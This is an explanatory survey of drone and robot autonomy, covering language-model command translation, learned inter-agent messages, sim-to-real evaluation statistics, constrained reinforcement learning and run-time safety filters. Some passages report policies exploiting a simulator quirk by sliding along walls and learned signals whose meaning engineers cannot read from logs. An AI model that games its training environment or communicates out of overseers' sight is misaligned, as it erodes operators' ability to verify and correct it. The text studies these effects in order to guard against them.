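A language model can translate one spoken or written order into instructions for a team of drones, but it may be much too slow to fly them. In *SkySim* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro Preview took about 50 seconds to plan a formation for 30 simulated drones. It chose correct positions for every shape in the test, and a conventional controller then flew the drones there without collisions.

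Many designs use the language model only to translate commands. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) uses a small model on local hardware to turn speech into structured data, and conventional planning software assigns the tasks. *CommandSwarm* (2026) turns speech or text into behaviour trees, branching plans of conditions and actions. A classifier screens for unsafe commands, a parser rejects malformed plans, and the robots can use only actions on an approved list.

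These checks don't catch every misunderstanding. If an operator says "search the north building" and the model writes "south", the plan still passes because it is well formed and uses only approved actions. Having the system repeat the order back before take-off would catch some of these errors.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission, and its drones located the incident in 95.7 percent of 255 simulated missions. Tests with real drones have been more modest. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash directed two small drones to read the numbers on three signs. One drone read 5 and the other read 20 and 35, which add up to 60, so the model sent the first drone to the chair marked 60. The researchers used four drones in simulation but only two in the real test, because each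 real drone ran its own Wi-Fi network and more than two interfered with one another.

Robots can also follow language without running a large model in the field. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) packs many team tasks into one very small network that runs on each robot, and reports tests on real robots. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) trains fast reinforcement learning policies to respond to teammates' messages in ordinary language, including ones not in the training data.

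### Can a person audit a learned code?

A learned message may be just a list of numbers, which is harder for an investigator reading a log to understand than an order like "search the north building". According to *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), analysing such messages may be limited to looking for patterns and grouping similar ones. Small vocabularies are easier to interpret. Mordatch and Abbeel could label their agents' symbols by hand, although the labels were their own interpretation. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) describes an attempt to train agents to use symbols that people can understand.

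A team of agents can perform well with a code that people cannot read. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents, each with 64 symbols, solved every task of the kind they had trained on. Their code had no reusable parts comparable to words, and they fully solved only 25.6 percent of unfamiliar combinations. However, in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found no correlation between how fully a code is built from such parts and how well it handles new combinations. Codes built this way were easier for new agents to learn. They may also be easier for people to learn, but the experiments involved only neural networks.

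An auditor can find out what a message does without knowing what it means. If replacing one symbol with another makes the partner stop in every test, the auditor has learned something about how both symbols affect the partner's behavior. But the result covers only the situations tested. Training also assigns symbols arbitrarily, so a retrained team may use a different code, and the auditor's earlier findings would no longer apply.

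A fixed protocol is safer for information that people will need to check, and robots can still learn in training when to send it. But the timing can carry a meaning that the engineers never intended. If a drone stops transmitting before every dive, its partners may learn to move out of the way when it goes silent, and engineers could not tell from a log of the messages' contents why the partners moved.

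## Measuring how a trained robot will behave

Before relying on a new policy, engineers may want to know whether the simulator is accurate, whether it ranks policies correctly, and how often the new policy will fail in the field. These questions need different measurements, because a simulator can closely reproduce a drone's motion but still rank the worse of two policies higher, or rank them correctly but greatly overstate how often the better one succeeds.

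### Replaying a real flight

Replay error measures the simulator's accuracy. Engineers record a real flight, feed the same commands into the simulator and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps and $s_t^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_t^{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real states at step $t$. A team can compute this from old flight logs, without risking a new policy on the hardware.

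During replay, the simulated drone follows the recorded commands regardless of its state, so a small error keeps growing. A policy controlling the drone would correct that error almost at once. Replay error therefore depends heavily on the length of the recording, and a large value may overstate the difficulty a policy would have.

A small value can mislead too, as prediction accuracy did in Singh's study, because the recording covers only the states that one policy visited.

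### Ranking the policies

Teams often use a simulator to choose between policies, which requires the right order more than the right path. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed testing several policies in both worlds and calculating the correlation between their scores:

$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

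SRCC stands for sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Here is an invented example with four policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
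|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| D | 60% | 90% | 50% |

For simulator 2, the differences from the average are −5, −15, 15 and 5 in simulation and −15, −5, 5 and 15 in reality. The product of each pair is 75, so the four products add up to 300. The squared differences add up to 500 in each set, so the correlation is 300/500, or 0.6. A team using this simulator would choose policy C, although D performs better in reality.

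Simulator 1 has a correlation of 1 and correctly ranks D first, but it predicts that D will fail one time in ten, when D really fails four times in ten. The mean bias error measures this offset by subtracting the average real score from the average simulated score. It is 30 points for simulator 1 and zero for simulator 2. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses mean bias error alongside correlation to evaluate surgical robots.

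*DREAM* (2026) reports a milder case from real robots. Simulations in its reconstructed scenes ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. Underestimating success is the more cautious error, but the correlation doesn't show whether a simulator underestimates or overestimates it.

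Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy, and ran nine navigation policies in both places with a small wheeled robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, which the simulator allowed, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. After the team changed a few simulator settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. They had picked the settings to raise this correlation, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the simulator predicts real performance. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on nine policies, and a standard calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.41 to 0.97.

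A correlation also applies only to the kind of test that produced it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robot arms, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The five policies it tested were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives the correlation for each type of change to the task.

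| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

VLA-Arena's predictions were nearly perfect when the wording of the instruction changed, but almost useless when the lighting or image quality changed. Briefly training the policies on REALM data before testing them in REALM raised its average correlation to 0.88. However, a correlation of 0.8 from five policies has a confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.99, so the differences between simulators are less certain than they appear in the table. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) earlier found a correlation of −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real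 tasks.

When simulation and real trials rank two policies differently, the real ranking is sometimes the wrong one. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) measures how often the two rankings agree, using 20 real and 80 simulated trials for each policy. If one policy succeeds in 12 of 20 real trials and the other in 9, the difference could easily be chance, and a simulation that ranks them the other way may be correct.

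### Counting failures

To estimate how often a policy fails, engineers have to run it and count. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials, and a confidence interval adds the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

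where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If many teams each ran their own trials and used this formula, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. Applied to published drone-racing results, it gives:

| Result | Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights completed by M23, MonoRace's most reliable network | 38 of 43 | 88.4% | 76–95% |
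| Flights completed by M17, its time-trial winner | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |
| Swift's wins against human champions | 15 of 25 | 60% | 41–77% |
| Minchan Kim's wins against TII Racing's drone | 5 of 9 | 56% | 27–81% |

The interval for Swift's win rate includes 50 percent, so its race results alone don't rule out an even match. The evidence for its speed is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues timed 483 laps by Swift and more than 300 by each human pilot, and Swift's laps were faster on average and varied less.

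The counts for M23 and M17 are weak evidence that M17, the faster network, was less reliable. Together, the two networks had seven failures in 50 flights. If they had been equally reliable, M17's seven flights would have included at least two of those failures about a quarter of the time. The recordings of M17's crashes are more informative than the count. M23's observed failure rate may also be slightly too low because the Delft team chose it as the best of several networks after seeing the results.

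A drone's fastest lap does not show how reliably it finishes races. In the January 2026 final, Kim raced against a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. According to Dajani, Kim often let the drone take an early lead, then flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. After they had won four heats each, Kim pushed harder from the start of the ninth, and the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. The drone lost the final by one heat, although DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* reports that its team had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds.

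The match doesn't establish that the best humans are ahead again. Nor did MonoRace's three wins in three heats, nine months earlier, establish that they had fallen behind. When a policy has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$. After three wins, the chance of losing a heat could still have been as high as 63 percent. After 300 flights without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 flights without a failure. At 17 seconds a flight, that is 14 hours of flying, not counting battery changes, and a single crash would mean more flights are needed.

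Drone papers rarely report that many flights. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone crossed three obstacle courses in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. The paper describes transfer to courses made mostly of poles as essentially lossless, but five successes in five flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a real drone repeated 10 of the 100 simulated test cases and never entered an obstacle's boundary, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. In another test, the drone reached all 12 goals but intruded by up to 8 centimetres on one leg.

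All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and take place under the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose a team makes 30 flights a day for ten days, and only the day's lighting can cause a crash. The team has tested ten lighting conditions, not 300, and the share of days with dangerous lighting could still be 26 percent. Competitions also change the conditions. Aaesha Al Shehhi of TII Racing told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera and that a nearby drone can disturb its sensors until it loses control. She said her team had trained with disturbances, but "you only discover the problems after the flight".

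### A hundred simulated races

Bahnam and colleagues ran each of MonoRace's networks 100 times in simulation, varying all physical parameters by up to 30 percent, and compared the results with real flights. Real completion times were close to the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well. All the networks completed about 90 percent of their simulated runs, including M17, which crashed twice in seven real flights.

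Seven flights are too few to rule out a 90 percent success rate, since M17's interval reaches 92 percent. The causes of the two crashes are better evidence against that rate, because both began with a corrupted position estimate, an error the simulator did not reproduce accurately. M23's real success rate was close to 90 percent, but the close match was partly luck, because most of its failures came from development work or hardware, which the simulation did not include.

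Another hardware fault could not have appeared in MonoRace's training simulator, which has no camera. The drone's long camera cables bent under high thrust and sometimes touched other electronics. The interference corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images in ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes.

Completion times are easier to predict because they depend mostly on thrust, drag and the route, which the simulator includes, but the predictions can still be wrong. In *ASTER* (2026), a quadrotor with a hanging load flew one loop in 1.34 seconds, against 0.98 in simulation, and two loops in 3.14 seconds, against 2.87. The single loop took 37 percent longer than predicted, although the paper describes the results as close.

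A safety claim based on simulation covers only the failures that the simulator can produce. Suppose control errors crash a drone in 2 percent of flights, and bad position estimates, which the simulator leaves out, crash it in another 8 percent. A million simulated flights would give a failure rate of 2 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points, when the real rate is 10 percent. More simulated flights would shrink the margin of error but would not bring the estimate closer to the real rate. A credible claim therefore needs a list of the ways the robot can fail, evidence of which ones the simulator reproduces, and real trials for the rest. Even then, the list can miss faults that nobody thought of, such as a loose camera cable.

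*A Practical Recipe* suggests checking whether the changes that reduce performance most in reality also reduce it most in simulation. On the real arms, unfamiliar objects reduced the policies' performance most, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes were much more harmful than unfamiliar objects.

Teams can also test a policy in a second simulator. Sun and colleagues trained their drone policies in one simulator and moved them unchanged to another, AirSim. They also ran the policies on real flight hardware connected to a simulation. Testing in a second simulator can expose a policy that relies on the first one's quirks, but not a problem that both simulators leave out. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning* ran 100 flights in a second simulator, found a worst intrusion of 9.7 centimetres into an obstacle's boundary, and proposes enlarging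 the obstacles in training to compensate. A margin equal to the worst of 100 runs isn't a guarantee, since there is about a 1 percent chance that the next run will be worse.

Failing to find a significant difference between simulation and reality is also only limited evidence that the two match. In *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a drone performed nine manoeuvres 20 times each in both settings, with average success rates of 62.8 percent in simulation and 61.7 percent in reality. The paper concludes that performance was statistically equivalent because the difference was not statistically significant. But with 180 flights in each setting, the true difference could be around 10 points in either direction.

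### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

If the simulator is biased but still informative, engineers can measure the bias in a few cases and correct for it. Prediction-powered inference does this with a known level of confidence. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms. In its simplest form, the estimate is

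$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f_i\right)$$

where the first sum averages $N$ runs that exist only in simulation. The second uses $n$ cases tested in both worlds, with real score $Y_i$ and simulated score $f_i$. Suppose 700 simulated cases average 0.75. In 60 paired cases, the simulator averages 0.80 and the real robot 0.70, so the simulator is 0.10 too generous and the corrected estimate is 0.65.

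Badithela and colleagues tested whether a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate could handle other objects. They used a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The policy received partial credit for a successful grasp. With 60 paired cases and 700 additional simulated objects, the 90 percent confidence interval was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method needed more than 25 percent fewer real trials to reach the same precision, and just over 20 percent fewer for a second policy.

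The saving depends on how well simulated scores track real ones case by case. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When the team left out the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. If simulated and real scores vary by the same amount, the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real scores only when the correlation is above 0.5. Below that, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the real trials alone. More simulations can't fix this, because the paired trials limit how precisely the team can estimate the simulator's bias.

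The guarantee also assumes that the test cases are random draws from the conditions the robot will meet. In these experiments, the additional simulated objects came from an online collection rather than the set used for the real objects, so the assumption held only approximately. The method also estimates an average score, which can hide uncommon failures. A failure that never appears in 60 paired trials could still occur in 5 percent of cases. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to delicate manipulation, using simulated scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting, and also depends on random sampling.

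### Searching for rare failures

Random testing wastes most of its runs on easy cases. Adversarial search instead varies the conditions to make the policy's score as low as possible. Suppose a drone crashes only when five conditions, such as gust strength and motor lag, are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. Random tests would produce that combination once in 100,000 runs. A search that tries ten values of one condition, keeps the worst and moves on to the next would need about 50 runs.

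The search works only if the score gets worse as the conditions approach the dangerous combination. If the drone flies perfectly until all five conditions are present, the scores give the search no guidance, and it may do no better than chance. It can also find crashes that happen only in the simulator, so engineers should repeat the important ones on hardware where they safely can. The search produces a list of failures but no failure rate, because it selects conditions by how badly the drone performs, regardless of how common they are. Badithela and colleagues also describe predictive red-teaming, which predicts whether a policy will succeed in new surroundings without running it there. Its rankings of difficult conditions have correlated strongly with real results.

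Importance sampling does give a rate. It simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then gives each failure less weight:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

$F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often its conditions occur in the field, and $q(x_i)$ is how often the test uses them. Suppose strong gusts affect one flight in 1,000, and the drone crashes in a fifth of those flights but never otherwise. Ordinary simulation would produce about two crashes in 10,000 runs. If half of 1,000 test runs have gusts, about 100 crash. Each counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a crash, so the total is about 0.2 crashes in 1,000 runs. This gives the correct rate of 0.0002 with far less random error than ordinary simulation.

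The crash-rate estimate can be no more accurate than the assumed frequency of gusts. If gusts actually affect one flight in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, however many runs the team adds. Badithela and colleagues raise this problem with earlier work on self-driving cars, which used importance sampling to calculate statistical confidence in a safety estimate. It is hard to model how often real conditions occur, so the resulting guarantee can be biased.

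### Real drones among simulated ones

Some tests are too dangerous or expensive to run entirely with real aircraft. A NASA-sponsored Cornell University team led by Mehrnaz Sabet put the simulation on board a real drone, which flew over an open field while its software responded to a dense virtual city. The team later flew two real drones this way, each responding to the other and to simulated traffic. It put them on a collision course to test whether they would coordinate and avoid each other. NASA describes a study of more than 10,000 runs and 200,000 hours of experimentation. That is about 23 years of flying, so nearly all of it must have been simulated.

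These flights include real wind, real motors and the real delay between a command and the drone's response, but they don't necessarily test perception. If the software is given the simulated aircraft's positions directly, the test can't show whether a camera would have spotted them in time. Relying on the results also means assuming that real traffic, including pilots who make mistakes, will behave like the simulated traffic.

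Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar mixture for a drone that catches another in a net. They trained the pursuer and its target against each other, then had a real drone chase a simulated one in an indoor arena, so a mistake couldn't destroy two aircraft. But the pursuer's policy receives the target's relative position and velocity as inputs, and the study doesn't address how to detect a real target.

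A simulated target also doesn't disturb the air around a real pursuer, whereas a pursuer with a net has to fly straight into a real target's turbulence. Kim told Dajani that he sometimes got "really dirty air" from other drones, and he kept his distance from the AI drone in the final heat to avoid its turbulence.

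## Limits on what the policy may do

Suppose a delivery drone must stay out of the airspace above a school. Engineers could use a penalty, which deducts points in training whenever the simulated drone enters that space. They could also use a constraint, which makes the training program look for the best policy that enters the space no more than a stated amount. The third option, and the only one that still operates after training, is a run-time check, which is software on the real drone that checks every command in flight and changes any that would take the drone over the school.

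### Why a penalty is not a limit

Training with a penalty still favours a forbidden action when the action gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each parcel and loses 30 for entering the school's airspace. If a shortcut over the school saves enough time to deliver one more parcel, the policy scores higher by flying around it. If the shortcut saves enough time for four more, the policy gains 40 points and loses 30, so training favours the shortcut.

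A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent this but could make the policy too cautious. If gusts push the drone over the boundary in 2 percent of deliveries to a neighbouring street, each delivery there earns 10 points but incurs an average penalty of 20, so the policy would learn not to deliver there.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties with constrained training in simulation. For a humanoid learning to squat without going too low, a penalty with the right weight worked about as well as a constraint, but the team saw no clear way to choose that weight in advance. For a drone avoiding moving obstacles, the policy trained with penalties took more risks for more reward, and larger penalties made training unstable. More careful tuning might have helped.

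### Limiting the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps a separate account of costs. With one cost, the standard form in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\leq d$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, $c$ is the cost of one step, such as 1 for each step over the school, and $d$ is the limit. Many training programs combine the two totals in a Lagrangian:

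$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right),\qquad \lambda\geq 0$$

As the program improves the policy to raise $L$, it also raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit $d$ and lowers it while the cost is below. The engineers therefore choose $d$, and the program finds the penalty weight $\lambda$. A choice of $d$ is easier to defend, because people can discuss whether one intrusion in 1,000 flights is acceptable but can't say much about whether a penalty of 30 points is. The adjustment can be unstable, though. In a simple simulated test in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the results of one such method varied widely between training runs.

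The constraint limits the expected cost, not the cost of each flight. Suppose the drone may spend an average of 0.1 seconds per flight over the school. A policy meets this limit if it spends 0.1 seconds there on every flight, but also if it avoids the school on 99 flights and spends 10 seconds over it on the hundredth.

Mestres and colleagues' method can instead limit the probability that a flight contains any violation. In their experiments, this version tended to stall learning, so they limited a measure based on the number of unsafe steps. This also limits the probability of a violation, because if flights average 0.01 unsafe steps, at most one flight in 100 can contain any. The limit is stricter than necessary, since a single flight with 50 unsafe steps uses up the allowance for 5,000 flights. In simulation, the drone kept a low violation rate while earning about the same reward as ordinary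 PPO, and a real Crazyflie avoided obstacles without further training. However, the team acknowledges that the experiments did not meet the conditions for the mathematical guarantee.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the stricter goal of satisfying the limit at every time step. A policy that meets this goal in the simulator still has no mechanism to enforce the limit on the real robot.

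### A drone nearing a wall

A safety filter provides such a mechanism. It receives the policy's command $u_\pi$ and sends on the closest command that satisfies a safety condition:

$$u=\arg\min_{u'}\ \|u'-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to the safety condition}$$

A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged.

For a drone flying towards a wall, the condition has to include speed as well as distance. A drone 2 metres from the wall can easily stop if it is moving at 1 metre per second, but not at 10. To be able to stop, it needs a distance of at least

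$$d\ \geq\ \frac{v^2}{2a}+vt+e$$

where $v$ is its speed, $a$ is the deceleration it can achieve, $t$ is the delay before braking starts and $e$ is the largest error in its position estimate. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and an error of 0.5 metres, that is $10+1+0.5=11.5$ metres.

A control barrier function turns this into a condition on each command. Let $h$ be the spare distance, $d$ minus the right-hand side of the formula. The drone is inside the safe set while $h$ is zero or more, and the filter requires

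$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \geq\ -\gamma h$$

so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. (Here $\gamma$ is a setting of the filter, not the discount.) If $u$ is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, working out the derivative gives

$$u\ \leq\ \frac{\gamma h-v}{v/a+t}$$

With $\gamma$ set to 1 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the limits are:

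| Distance to wall | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed towards the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 31.5 m | 20 m | 4.8 m/s² |
| 21.5 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 16.5 m | 5 m | −2.4 m/s² (braking) |
| 11.5 m | 0 | −4.8 m/s² (braking) |

If the policy asks for 3 metres per second squared of acceleration at 16.5 metres, the filter brakes at 2.4 instead.

If the real drone can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because of a tailwind, it needs $12.5+1+0.5=14$ metres, so the filter approves unsafe states between 11.5 and 14 metres. A drone approaching from far away may still stop, because the filter slows it early. But if the wall first comes into view at 12 metres, the drone can still hit it at 4 metres per second, even with full braking. The filter's braking figure comes from a model of the drone, so the reality gap affects the limit too. Engineers can assume weaker braking, but the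 drone must then fly more slowly. If they assume 3 metres per second squared, the drone must keep 18.2 metres away at this speed.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) addresses the same problem around circular obstacles. Ignoring the braking limit can make a filter useless. In a one-dimensional simulation, Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested a filter designed as if speed could change instantly. It kept nearly every run safe at a cautious setting and none at a less cautious one, although a safe course existed each time.

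Engineers can also measure how the real robot departs from the model. For *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) recorded how a Unitree G1 humanoid strayed from its commanded motion when walking without obstacles, and trained a network to predict the spread of these errors. SHIELD's filter uses these predictions to adjust the velocity commands sent to a learned walking policy. With the filter, the robot walked outdoors among pedestrians using only its own sensors. The method limits the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps, but this limit holds only as long as the errors resemble the recorded ones.

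### Filtered policies in tests

In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) added a barrier-function filter to a policy that flies a quadrotor from depth images. They ran 400 simulated flights at each speed through fields of poles and frames. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached its goal without a collision.

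| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

The filter changed the command in about 13 percent of steps and hardly reduced average speed. The paper describes the filtered commands as provably safe, yet more than half of the flights at 9 metres per second failed. Some of these failures may be drones that got stuck, but the filter uses only the nearest visible obstacle point, and its published formula has no limit on how hard the drone can brake. Moving obstacles also caused problems, mostly when they came from outside the camera's view. When there were many of them, the success rate was 64 percent.

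On the real drone, the team ran 40 indoor flights at each speed, with the filter on. One failed at 5 metres per second and three at 7. The team ran no real flights without the filter, so these results don't show how much the filter contributed.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues compared filters on a simulated G1 humanoid that had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area. In a second task, the robot was pushed at the start. They ran 4,096 episodes of each task.

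| Method | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Hand-designed filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| Learned filter (*FAITH*) | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

In the walking task, the learned filter reduced the reward by 3 percent, compared with 14 percent for the hand-designed one. In the push task, it reduced the reward by 35 percent, and its safety advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The team also demonstrated the learned filter on a real G1 but did not measure safety rates there.

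If a filter plans ahead, its plan may also be out of date by the time it is ready. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated the next few footsteps of a four-legged Unitree Go2 and moved any that would lead to a collision. Doubling the search rounds from three to six reduced the violations in the plans from 9.1 to 6.5 per episode, but the number of time steps in which the simulated robot touched an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8, because planning took about 640 milliseconds instead of 260. Most of the remaining contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the policy took extra steps, neither of which the filter controlled. The real Go2 completed all its runs, but it was connected by cable to an external computer, and the filter already had the obstacles' positions.

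The same weakness appears when a filter corrects a plan that another controller then follows imperfectly. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), adding a filter to a simulated humanoid reduced its violation score from 1.0 to 0.23. Including safety in the training reward, without a filter, reduced it to 0.13. Using both reduced it to zero, though in only one trial.

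Policies do better if they train with the filter they will use. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a drone whose policy had trained without the filter stopped in a maze once the filter was added, while a policy trained with the filter kept enough forward acceleration to get round the bend. In a simulated driving task, Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that a policy that had not trained through the filter earned less than half the reward of one that had.

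In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), researchers trained drones with a safety filter, then flew groups of three and five real drones without it. This saves computation but removes the check at run time. *SIGN* (2025) does the opposite, letting simulated drones hit obstacles in training because strict safety would hinder exploration in narrow rooms, then adding a separate safety module to the real drone.

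### Backup controllers and the aviation standard

Instead of correcting each command, a monitor can hand control to a simpler, trusted controller when it detects danger. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. The relevant standard for drones is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM International. It divides the system into five parts:

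- The **complex function** is the part nobody has certified by the usual methods, such as a learned policy.
- The **input manager** checks the sensor data for consistency.
- The **safety monitor** watches for dangerous behaviour.
- The **recovery function** is the backup controller, such as one that brakes and hovers.
- The **switch** connects either the policy or the backup to the aircraft.

Everything except the complex function has to meet aviation's normal level of evidence. The standard also separates the limit from the threshold that triggers the backup. In the wall example, the limit is the wall and the threshold is 11.5 metres away. The system covers only dangers that the monitor can detect and the backup can deal with.

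ASTM's arrangement also makes it easier to replace the policy after certification, since the parts that guarantee safety stay the same. This would help with robots that are retrained after approval, as long as the new policy stays within the situations the monitor and backup cover. The standard does not grant permission to fly. ASTM notes that when it prepared the text, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

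The best-known working example is automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets, which predicts when the aircraft will hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. It uses no machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the human pilot is the uncertified complex function in this case.

A monitor can decide when to step in by simulating the backup manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define the margin as

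$$h_I(x)=\min\left\{\min_{0\leq\theta\leq T}h\left(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\right),\ h_b\left(\varphi_b(T,x)\right)\right\}$$

where $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from state $x$. The first term is the smallest safety margin along the way. The second shows whether, after $T$ seconds, the aircraft reaches a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight. As the margin shrinks, the software blends the two commands, giving the backup more and more weight. It kept a modified F-16, the X-62A, within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, though it was supervising a human pilot and not a learned policy. The prediction needs a model of the aircraft, so an error in that model affects this margin much as wrong braking affects the wall example.

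The backup can even be a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a monitor can check each manoeuvre the network generates before the aircraft relies on it. If the network fails to produce a new safe manoeuvre, the aircraft follows the last one that passed.

### Geofences and lost links

A geofence is a boundary on a map that software keeps a drone inside or outside. The software must act before the drone reaches the line because the drone needs room to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft needs even more room because it can't stop in the air and has to turn instead. At 25 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, its turning radius is $25^2/5=125$ metres, so if it flies straight at the boundary, it must start turning at least that far away. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier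 Functions* (2024) develops filters for such aircraft that handle the boundary and other traffic together.

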